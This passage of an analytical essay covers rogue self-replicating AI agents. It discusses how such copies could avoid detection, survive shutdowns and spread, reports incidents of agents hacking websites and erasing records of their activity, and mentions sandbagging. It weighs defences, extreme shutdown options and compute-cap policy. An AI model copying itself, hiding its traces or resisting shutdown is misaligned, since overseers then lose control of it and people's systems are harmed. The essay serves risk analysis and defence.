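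| Trace | Who could see it | Ordinary activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for vulnerable machines | Network operators, owners of the targets | Security surveys, ordinary malicious software |
| Transfer of many gigabytes | Hosting and cloud firms, network operators | Backups, downloads of AI models |
| Heavy, constant use of a chip | The machine's owner, the cloud firm that rents it out | Any business that runs AI |
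| Deposits, rent and new accounts | Cloud firms, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges | Small online companies |
| Requests to a closed model | The company that runs the model | Lawful agents |

The last column shows the main difficulty. Suppose a cloud firm rents out 100,000 machines that run AI models, and ten of them host rogue copies. An alarm that catches 90% of rogue copies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent machines would flag about 1,000 machines, of which nine would host rogue copies. If the firm investigated only machines that set off two independent alarms of this quality, it would have about 18 to check, and eight would host rogue copies. But the two alarms may rely on traces that different organisations see. A bank can see that a customer pays for computing but not what the computer does, and the cloud firm may not know where the money came from.

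### Why detection is slow

Air and colleagues give four reasons why defenders could miss the copies. Their agents transferred the weights by different methods in different runs. The agents also set up each copy differently, so there was no standard set of files to look for. Companies that work with AI move and run large models every day. Each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, which is faster than people can investigate and remove them.

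The variety of methods is mainly a problem for security software that searches for known files. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, already advises defenders to look for unusual behaviour instead, because human attackers also keep changing their tools. The resemblance to legitimate work is a more serious problem, but only at organisations that run AI models themselves, because a model that started running anywhere else, such as on a dentist's server, would be suspicious.

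The agents copied themselves quickly in the test partly because they knew which machine to attack. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade assumed an unlimited supply of such targets. In the simulation, copies made by Opus reached 13,000 within 12 hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit rather than a forecast. An outbreak that fast would also attract attention, because on the same day thousands of owners would find their expensive AI servers running unauthorized work.

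Air and colleagues cite an out-of-date median of ten days to detect an intrusion. According to Kutscher, the median was 11 days in Mandiant's previous report and 14 in the newest. For espionage it was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall increase largely to intruders who hide on network-edge equipment that lacks the usual monitoring. In 48% of all cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation.

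If a third of a copy's attempts on suitable machines succeed and it survives for 14 days, like the median intruder, the population holds its size when each copy finds a suitable machine about every four and a half days. If copies survive for ten days, each needs to find one about every three days. If they survive for 122 days, one about every 40 days is enough. It is unclear which survival time best fits rogue agents. Ransomware gangs lower the median because they announce themselves when they demand money, which a rogue agent might never do. Spies stay quiet, but their software doesn't occupy a whole AI chip, as a rogue agent's would.

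Evidence of what rogue agents have done can go unexamined for months, as it did with OpenAI's agents in 2026. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the firm Asymmetric Security traced the agents' activity on 55 websites between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public, but the agents also tried to create accounts and find exposed configuration files, and there was evidence that they had tried to erase records of what they did. Asymmetric had begun investigating only days before it published, so outsiders could piece together much of the activity quickly once they looked. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes another outside investigation, which suggested that the agents may have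 attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Where someone could switch them off

Agents on an AI company's own servers are the easiest to stop. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. But according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. In the same report, METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months. A tester whom METR placed inside Anthropic estimated that the company would catch a rogue model within days, or at most weeks. Such a model would have to keep its story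 consistent across cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains.

Outside the company, how easily an agent can be detected and shut down depends largely on where its model runs. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent that calls a company's model, such as one built with the open-source harness OpenClaw, is defined by a few small text files. It can therefore copy itself without the large transfer that might give it away, and the copy needs no AI chip. But the company that runs the model can see what the agent is trying to do and close its account. Copies with accounts at several companies would survive until all of those companies acted, and the companies that host open-weight models may not all be equally vigilant.

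Agents that carry their own weights and run in data centres don't need a model company, but every machine they use has an owner, and usually a hosting firm that can turn it off. There are also far fewer such machines than computers in general. Getting everyone to act is harder. In Palisade's demonstration, a chain of four copies crossed four countries and used three hosting firms. The Decoder reports that Palisade considers this a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut an agent down. But a hosting firm doesn't need a foreign court's permission to switch off its own machine, so borders matter most when a firm doesn't cooperate or investigators don't know which firm to ask.

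No such firm controls home devices. Nolan notes that the largest frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters and can run only in data centres. But nobody controls where a small open-weight model runs. The owner of a television box rarely knows what software is on it, and its manufacturer may never update it. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic advises people to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for "a world where [the replicators] are here to stay".

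Anthropic's experiment with television boxes suggests a weakness in running a rogue model across many small devices. It took 15 boxes to run one copy of a capable model. If each box has a 5% chance of going offline on a given day, there is only a 46% chance that all 15 stay online that day. The copy would need spare boxes and software that can quickly move pieces of the model to them. Internet providers could also notice boxes that constantly exchange data with one another.

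Growth on home devices would also be slow. If a population of agents doubled every three days, in line with Anthropic's estimate, it would take about two months to grow from one device to a million. Internet providers and device makers would have time to react if someone detected the spread.

### What happened to earlier worms and botnets

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled by an operator. Defenders have fought botnets for more than twenty years, and three large ones give some idea of what to expect from rogue AI agents.

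| Botnet | Size at its height | What defenders did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | 9 to 15 million computers, by various estimates | Blocked the web addresses from which it took orders | Nearly a million infected computers six years later |
| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices | Prosecuted its three makers | Its published source code, and many successors |
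| BadBox 2.0 (2025) | Over 10 million Android devices, by Google's count | Cut off part of its control network; Google sued the operators | Devices that often had the malicious software on them when sold |

Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed. Each day it calculated a new list of web addresses and checked them for orders. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses, so the worm's makers got little use out of their huge network. But the worm stayed on the computers. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology still counted nearly a million infected machines and found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Measured from the lowest estimate of the peak, the number of infected machines had fallen by about 30% a year, or 0.1% a day. On neglected computers,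 defenders may therefore shut down far less than the 5% a day assumed in the earlier example of a renting population.

The Mirai malware got into devices by trying common factory passwords, and early on the number of infected devices doubled roughly every 75 minutes. Restarting a device removed it, but if the password stayed the same, the device could be infected again within minutes. Its makers pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had already published the source code, and other people went on building botnets from it. The police could not recall the published code, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

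The BadBox 2.0 botnet ran on cheap television boxes and similar devices. Google and several security firms disrupted part of it in March 2025, when they knew of about a million infected devices. In July, Google put the number at over ten million, though better counting may explain some of the increase. The malware often came installed from the factory, so many owners could get rid of it only by throwing the device away.

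These cases are famous because they were large and long-lasting. Most malicious software never spreads as far, so a typical outbreak of rogue agents would probably be easier to deal with. But in all three cases, defenders had much more success against the people running the software than against the infected devices.

That is a problem for fighting rogue agents, because nobody is in charge of them. Once its orders stopped coming, a computer infected with Conficker did little more than try to spread. An agent with its own model can keep choosing targets and making other decisions without orders. Repairing one flaw also would not stop an agent that works out a new attack for each machine, as the Toronto worm does.

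An agent, however, is much larger than an ordinary botnet program. Conficker took up well under a megabyte, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, thousands of times as much, even if each parameter needs only half a byte. That would fill the entire memory of one of the television boxes Anthropic bought, leaving it unable to play television. The owner is likely to notice that, but may never notice a small botnet program.

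### Eradicating a population or keeping it small

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a rogue AI from removing it. Containment allows copies to survive as long as they can't operate freely. People have to remove every copy before lifting the restrictions, because any that survive could start spreading again. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might already have left inactive copies on other devices. A stored file of weights uses no processor and sends no messages, so it leaves few of the usual traces, but it can't run until something starts it.

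Removing every copy of a rogue agent is extremely difficult. If there are 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, an average of ten will escape, and the chance that none escapes is about 0.004%. To have an even chance of removing them all, defenders would need a 99.93% chance of finding each copy.

AI agents that survived a mass shutdown could quickly replace the lost copies. Suppose a population of 10,000 doubles every five days and a large police operation removes 99% of it. The remaining 100 copies would grow back to 10,000 in about 33 days if nothing else changed. At that doubling rate, the population grows by about 15% a day, so defenders could shrink it without finding every copy if they permanently raised the daily loss rate by more than 15 percentage points.

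If rogue agents run on an open-weight model, removing every copy would not prevent their return, because someone could download the same model and release it again. Keeping the population small is more realistic than eradicating it permanently, and it requires lasting changes to the machines and companies the agents rely on, which would achieve much more than a single sweep.

### Shutting down networks and power

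If a rogue AI had already spread across the world and threatened catastrophe, governments might consider much more drastic steps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might try alone and at short notice, none of which looks reliable.

Nuclear explosions in space would produce electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that hitting the whole contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and hitting a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive even if the power grid that people depend on failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the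 explosions for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. Vermeer thinks the easiest part to attack may be the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers are based in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most websites reachable for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting cables and disconnecting the largest exchange points would slow traffic without stopping it. Any shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove the copies without the internet to coordinate their work.

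The third option is to release specialised AI programs that spread by themselves and either delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too. The Welchia worm of 2003 is a modest precedent. It spread through the same flaw as another worm, Blaster, then deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

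These measures are meant for an AI that threatens human survival, and Vermeer deliberately leaves out local ones such as cutting the power to one data centre. Gruetzemacher proposes a scale of responses that starts with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then moves to dividing or shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. The last step is shutting down electricity, which would do catastrophic harm and is reserved for when the alternative is worse. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would make the harsher steps less deadly, so leaders might be more willing to take them in time.

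Defenders would also have to know who or what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether China, terrorists or rogue AI agents were behind it. Many thought that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread everywhere, so the exercises are evidence about how prepared governments are, not about how likely such a spread is.

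### Hardening, customer checks and preparation

Defenders can do much more before agents have spread widely. Making devices harder to break into reduces the number of machines that agents could use. Since 2024, for example, British law has banned the kind of shared factory password that the Mirai malware used to infect devices. A law like this works slowly, because people keep old devices for years, and it does little about sellers who ignore it.

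Fixing software flaws quickly also helps, but Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw an average of seven days before its fix was released. So network owners also need barriers between parts of their networks, to keep an agent that gets into one machine from reaching all the others.

Cloud firms could check customers' identities before renting out AI chips, limit how many chips a new account can use, and call the account's owner when use suddenly jumps. The models that Black and colleagues tested in early 2025 struggled with identity checks, though newer ones may do better. An agent with a stolen account avoids the check because the real customer has already passed it. Kutscher describes attackers who steal the tokens that keep people logged in, and recommends verifying identity continuously rather than once. Checks also have to cover most of the market, or agents will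 move to firms that don't run them.

The owner of an infected machine has to switch off the copy, change passwords and look for files that later agents could use, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, but Kutscher mentions intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days, by which time the evidence of how they began was gone. Keeping logs for longer would help investigators find the machine a copy came from and any further copies it made. Hosting firms would also need a quick way to warn one another, or an agent removed by one could open an account with another.

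These measures don't have to be perfect, because their effects multiply. In the earlier example of a population that steals its machines, each copy left 3.3 successors. If hardening halves the number of suitable machines a copy finds, and faster detection halves the time it survives, the reproduction number falls to about 0.8 and the population shrinks. But this applies only to machines whose owners take both measures. On unmaintained machines, the reproduction number could stay at 3.3.

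## Catastrophe in itself or early warning sign

A population of rogue agents could probably survive on neglected machines for years, even if well-run networks removed it. Some botnets already persist this way without causing a catastrophe, so persistence alone isn't catastrophic. Some researchers think a replicating agent that nobody can remove would eventually lead to a catastrophe. Others think the ability to replicate matters mainly because a model that has it probably has more dangerous abilities too.

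### The point of no return

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, made the case for the first view in a 2024 essay with Epiphanie Gedeon. Segerie argues that once an open-weight or leaked model can earn enough to pay for its own computers and adapt well enough to avoid shutdown, it is probably too late to stop it. People will have saved the weights and can restart the agent. Copies can also lie dormant on private computers, and the agent can spread again from any one that survives. Shutting down the internet long enough to find them all would starve cities, because their food supply depends on it.

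Segerie then expects natural selection to make a permanent population dangerous, as the pressure to evade removal eventually pushes the agents towards taking control from people. Segerie puts the chance that fully adaptive agents would set off an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%. This figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and it applies only to agents that can hide and resist shutdown. Segerie thinks the earliest replicating agents might be stupid enough for people to stop, and worries much more about the next generation.

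The argument doesn't depend on the first population being dangerous. Suppose a permanent population has a 1% chance each year of turning into something catastrophic. After 30 years the total chance is about 26%, and anyone who waited for proof of harm has lost the opportunity to prevent it. But if the agents stop improving, the yearly chance could fall to almost nothing as defences get better. Gedeon thought the argument depended mainly on whether replicating agents level off or keep growing in ability and in their drive to take over, and on how long a takeover would take. Gedeon was very unsure whether the agents would level off, and could imagine many scenarios in which they stagnate.

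For an open-weight model, the irreversible step also comes earlier than Segerie's phrase suggests, when the weights are published. Releasing the agent later adds some captured machines, some stolen passwords and whatever the copies have learned, all of which are useful to the agent but replaceable.

### Replication as a measuring stick

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote the most influential reply. He did not find ARA a compelling threat from models of roughly human ability, or slightly more. He argued that such agents would operate at the edges of society and spend much of their effort avoiding being shut down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models with a tiny fraction of the computing power. If they had serious money to spend, they would also have to fool the police and the banks. Ngo accepted that a superintelligence could do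 all of this, with terrible results, but said it would also be dangerous in many other ways.

Ngo also recalled that researchers began testing for ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure than they are, and that people later forgot this. Ngo reported that "Paul" regretted how widely others had come to treat ARA as a threat in its own right. This is almost certainly Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began. The remark is second-hand, and the group's own first report supports it only partly. Kinniment and colleagues did single out ARA because it makes the worst case harder to estimate, which is a reason to measure it. But they also treated it as more than a benchmark, describing harm that large numbers of copies could do.

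Another participant in the discussion defended ARA as a test of danger, arguing that a model that can't rent a computer and keep itself running on it is unlikely to be able to do anything much worse by itself. Failing the test would therefore rule out most direct danger. Ngo agreed, but thought this was because the test was so easy. A decent software engineer could do what ARA requires, whereas the more plausible disasters involve expert or superhuman hacking. Ngo therefore expected models to become capable of ARA well before they could cause such disasters.

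The abilities have not arrived in that order. By the autumn of 2026 anyone could download a model able to build sophisticated attacks, while the best closed models were still losing money when they ran online shops. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without copying their weights anywhere. A test for complete ARA, including the ability to earn money, would have given no warning of either development. Tests of single skills gave more warning, since scores for replication skills rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, before the worst incidents. The component skills of replication are therefore more useful as warning signs than the complete ability, which may be among the last to appear.

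Ngo compared the situation to a race between the United States and China to build a weapon far worse than a nuclear bomb. Rogue agents would be like North Korea's weapons programme, a real but smaller problem that falls further behind as the race goes on. If the United States and China found the will to stop their race, they could easily deal with North Korea's programme too. By the same reasoning, a world able to pause AI development could also deprive rogue agents of computers.

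The analogy may be too reassuring. AI companies are easy to find and stop because they have offices, employees and bank accounts, but rogue agents need none of these in any one place. One participant guessed that having powerful AI at large would make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to work, which would lower a 50% chance of success to 40%. Rogue agents would also keep improving during a pause if they could, while the companies would not. Even a rogue population that does little damage itself could therefore take away the option of stopping AI development later, which may be the best reason to worry about it.

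### What Amodei warned of

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most prominent warning about rogue agents in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) imagines a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, but with "a similar level of *misalignment*". Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, between about March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it with a persistent botnet. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and later swarms could do more if AI grew more powerful and safeguards did not keep up. Many people heard this conditional warning as a prediction that AI would take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei chose that timeframe in the belief that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build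 its own successors.

Amodei is therefore describing what a swarm could do, assuming it is misaligned enough to try. The essay gives no probability for either the capability or the misalignment. It also doesn't mention agents copying their own weights. A swarm could in principle run a botnet from its developer's servers without doing so, but the developer could then switch it off, as OpenAI did in July. The word "persistent" in the warning makes replication relevant, because to survive a shutdown the swarm would need to have models running on machines it controlled or leave behind simpler malicious software that needs no model.

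Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be at least 20 times that of NotPetya, a 2017 worm that the White House estimated had cost about $10 billion. It would still be less than 1% of the world's annual output. That would be an economic disaster, but countries recover from such disasters, and Amodei is more afraid of what could follow. Amodei asks for slower progress but says this does not mean halting model training.

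Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that many security experts doubted the warning. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, which the essay doesn't explain. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea far-fetched and complained that its proponents skip the steps between concept and reality.

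Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, argued that AI agents would face a constraint that ordinary botnets never had. An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run once it has captured its devices. A swarm of AI agents also needs a model. If it uses a commercial one, the model's owner can monitor the swarm and cut it off, and if it uses an open one, it has to pay for computing. Lee's point about open models overlooks theft, since the Toronto worm moved its model onto machines it had captured and paid nothing for them. He is still right that the constraint exists, because machines that can run a good model are scarce and their owners value them.

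Other experts told Sabin that swarms were already dangerous. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, said that they could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising just a few widely used software suppliers. ABC News recalls that in 2024 one security firm's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. The firm was trying to repair that accident within hours, whereas an attacker with the same access would try to make repairs harder. This narrower version of Amodei's warning is much easier to believe than a takeover of the entire internet, and it doesn't require agents to replicate.

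### What turns copies into mass harm

A million copies of a harmless program are harmless, so replication has to combine with something else before many people get hurt. For some kinds of harm, though, the number of copies is enough. Fraud is the clearest example, because each additional copy can deceive more victims. A copy that steals $60 a day, the figure used earlier for a copy's earnings, would steal about $22,000 a year. Causing the $300 billion of annual damage Amodei has in mind would require nearly 14 million such copies. The two million devices of the Kimwolf botnet could run about 133,000 copies, which would steal about $2.9 billion a year. That would make them one of the world's largest criminal enterprises, but it is only about 1% of Amodei's figure, and the income per copy would fall as they competed for victims.

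Destructive cyberattacks cost victims far more than theft earns the thief. NotPetya, a small program with no intelligence, made computers unusable by scrambling their data. Even a weak population of rogue agents could do a great deal of damage in the same way. Most rogue agents would have a reason not to, because they need working computers and victims who still have money. That reason would not apply if the person who released the agents wanted destruction for its own sake, or if the agents had a goal that did not depend on the internet.

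Greater capability matters most where one success is enough, such as an attack on a power grid or a software supplier. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per month of carrying out such an attack. One copy working for a year has a chance of about 1.2%, and a hundred copies have a chance of about 70%. On these assumptions, replication and persistence make an unlikely disaster likely. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model is incapable of the attack, adding copies won't make it succeed.

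Attacks do more damage when they are coordinated. A country that can repair one damaged power station at a time will cope with ten attacks spread over a year, but ten on the same night could leave it without electricity for weeks, and hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks would fail when their backup power ran out. Hundreds of copies of OpenAI's agents have already divided up work and followed a coordinator, but they did so on a shared message board that OpenAI could have closed. Copies scattered over hijacked machines would have to communicate without being detected.

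Access may be the hardest thing for a rogue agent to obtain. An agent on a hijacked server starts with no authority over anything important. To make a biological weapon, it would also need a laboratory and human helpers, any of whom might report it. A model deployed by a company or government may have passwords, trust and control of equipment from the start. A terrorist with a laboratory could likewise use a single copy of a capable model, without any replication.

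| Population | Harm it could do | What holds it back | What replication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and persistent | Fraud, spam and hijacked computers, year after year | Competition for victims, better defences | Most of the harm, which grows with the number of copies |
| Strong and small | One very damaging attack, or expert help for a terrorist | Few attempts, little access, the need for human helpers | More attempts, and survival after a shutdown |
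| Strong and large | Simultaneous attacks on many systems, resistance to being shut down | Scarcity of chips that can run a strong model, defenders with AI of their own | The difference between an attack and a lasting loss of control |

A weak, persistent population of rogue agents is the easiest of the three to imagine with present technology. It would resemble organised cybercrime, and on its own it would not justify restricting AI everywhere. A small, strong group is more dangerous, but most of the danger comes from the model's abilities and would exist if a person used the model instead.

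Only the third kind fits the phrase "catastrophe in itself", but it would have to obtain many AI chips, an obstacle the other two largely avoid. Each copy of today's strongest open-weight models needs a dozen or more of these chips, which sit in closely watched data centres. One participant in a later round of the debate over Segerie's essay forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the world's computing power for running AI. That is a guess, but people usually notice when large numbers of valuable machines go missing.

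A weak population could become a strong one in three ways. It could train a better model, but it is unlikely to have nearly enough computing power. Kimwolf's devices together match about 40 H100 chips. At full speed, they would take almost ten months to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed caps, and about 800 years to complete one of 10^27. Home internet connections would make training take even longer. The population could also steal a frontier model's weights, which would require beating the security of a leading AI company. Or it could wait for someone to publish a better model small enough to run on its machines. Waiting requires no effort, and such models have come out every few months.

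The third way is the most likely, so the population's strength depends on what developers publish. People could also release new agents using a new model on the day it is published, so an old population's only advantage would be the machines it had already captured. A million captured machines could be a large advantage. But if a new population could exploit the same weaknesses to reach that size within two months, the old one would have a head start of only about two months.

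### How AI companies changed their thresholds

The leading AI companies have published rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and at first these rules gave replication a prominent place. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. One of the triggers was autonomous replication and adaptation, so for about a year a model's ability to replicate could in principle have halted Anthropic's work.

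In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing, and Anthropic would speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but it no longer had to apply them automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had originally chosen ARA because it wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the abilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards. Its tests of autonomy at the time aimed at tasks that take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026), which are far less demanding than running a hidden business and evading the police.

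The same revision added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research, an ability that replaced replication as the early warning sign. Anthropic described this ability as a danger because AI could then improve faster than people could assess it, and as a possible sign that AI would soon automate research in other fields.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI in positions where it could do serious sabotage. Replication is no longer among them. The changelog gives no specific reason for dropping the checkpoint, but it does explain the broader rewrite, which separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while less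 careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

The policy's threshold for misaligned AI shows how far the company has moved towards Ngo's view. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The company expects that in the near term these will be models working inside AI companies, where, unlike an agent hiding on a stolen server, they could influence how their successors are trained and tested.

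OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its first framework, a draft from late 2023, had covered replication under a top-level category for model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "Tracked Categories", which The Decoder lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved replication to a second group, the "Research Categories". In its announcement, OpenAI said these areas could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it was working on threat models and better tests for them.

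Observers disagreed about the change. Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised the new framework for putting more emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change, saw it as a demotion of autonomous replication, and rejected OpenAI's explanation that the risk was "insufficiently mature". The AI Security Institute had published *RepliBench* the same week, and thezvi took its results as a sign that autonomous replication was close.

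According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Replication is plausible and new, *RepliBench* had made it at least partly measurable, and its irreversibility is the core of Segerie's case. The remaining disagreement is about severity. It is hard to say how replication would do severe harm without some other dangerous ability, and a company that already tracks hacking, weapons and self-improvement may reasonably think it has the other abilities covered. But separate tests could miss a dangerous combination. A model that falls just short of the threshold for hacking might still be far more dangerous than its score suggests if thousands of copies can keep trying for a year.

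Google DeepMind also dropped its replication threshold in February 2025. Its first framework, in May 2024, had set one for models that could acquire resources and use them to sustain more copies of themselves on rented hardware. All three companies would have had to slow down or spend more if replication had remained a trigger, so they had an interest in removing it. Still, the reason Anthropic gave in 2024 has held up fairly well. Models have since passed many tests of their ability to copy themselves, and the serious incidents have come from hacking and poor supervision.

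### Blocking the ability or acting on the signal

People who see replication as a catastrophe in itself have to stop the ability from reaching the public. A single release would be enough to cause the catastrophe, so any measure has to cover every country and company and take effect before the first capable model can be downloaded. This is why Segerie called for a nonproliferation treaty. Gedeon also favoured a smaller step, identity checks at every firm that rents out computers, which could slow the first stages of an outbreak. On this view, a cap on training compute is one way to keep the ability from existing, and its supporters have to act before there is evidence of harm.

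If replication is mainly a warning sign, people don't have to do everything possible to prevent it, but they do have to decide in advance how to respond. The time available depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a company finds that its best closed model can replicate against realistic defences, the comparisons given earlier suggest that a downloadable model will match it in roughly four to seven months. That is long enough to warn hosting firms and repair widely used software, but much too short to negotiate a treaty. Governments that wanted a cap to take effect only after a warning would have to agree on the cap, the test and the inspections beforehand, leaving only the starting date open.

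The signal would also have to be reliable. Scores depend heavily on the harness, as the disagreement between Pan and colleagues and the AI companies showed, so a weak harness could hide an ability for months. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI grouped sandbagging with replication among its research categories in 2025. False alarms are a problem too. Anthropic's original trigger would have required expensive safeguards for models that the company later decided didn't need them, and a government that had stopped all large training runs on the same evidence would have found it hard to do it again.

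Anthropic's experience also shows how easily a company can change its own trigger. It weakened its ARA threshold 13 months after adopting it, and 16 months after that it dropped the checkpoint that had replaced the threshold. Both changes may have been right, since a company should correct its rules as it learns more about a danger. But a rule that the company can rewrite when a model gets close to the threshold gives outsiders little assurance. A trigger in a treaty would be harder to change, even when a change was warranted.

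In the later round of debate, two participants disagreed about whether a first real outbreak would serve as a warning. One argued that rogue agents at large might even reduce the risk of extinction, because they would frighten people into securing their computers and taking misaligned AI seriously while the agents were still weak. The other replied that the agents might instead become a background nuisance, so that people got used to a low level of harm from rogue AI. The history of botnets supports the second view. Conficker was still on nearly a million computers after six years. The attack on Hugging Face did far less damage but got far more attention, probably because it was sudden and strange, which a rogue population that grew slowly and lived off petty fraud would not be.

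## What a training-compute cap would prevent, and at what cost

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training compute to prevent superintelligence. Neither its overview of the risks nor its articles on training and chips mentions self-replication. Anyone who wants a cap because of rogue agents therefore needs to check whether the treaty's cap would work against them too.

### The proposed limits

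Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years. Their draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

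Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP was slightly less than developers were using in mid-2025 for models near the frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. They expected models below the limit to be safe with the training methods of the time, and wanted a margin in case the methods improved. They set the limit low because they think one that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. One precedent for setting a limit below what already exists is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

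Other proposed thresholds differ by a factor of up to a million. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds of 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. The highest in the comparison mentioned earlier is 10^27. This range suggests that nobody knows how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

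Some laws already contain compute thresholds, but crossing them is legal.

| Training compute | Source of the threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft, for further training of existing models | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft, for new models | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks |
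| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | The developer must report serious incidents; the largest must also publish safety plans |

California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which also had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The EU law's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the risks developers should consider, but the law imposes only duties. The treaty that would impose a ban is about something other than self-replication.

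### The compute behind models that already replicate

A cap can prevent only models that need more compute than it allows. A common rule of thumb for estimating a model's training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

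Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models that copied themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues, has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion per token.

Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens and its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. The table assumes that Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 used as many as Qwen3. The smallest model that succeeded in the tests by Pan and colleagues had about 14 billion parameters. They tested two models of that size, so the table includes both.

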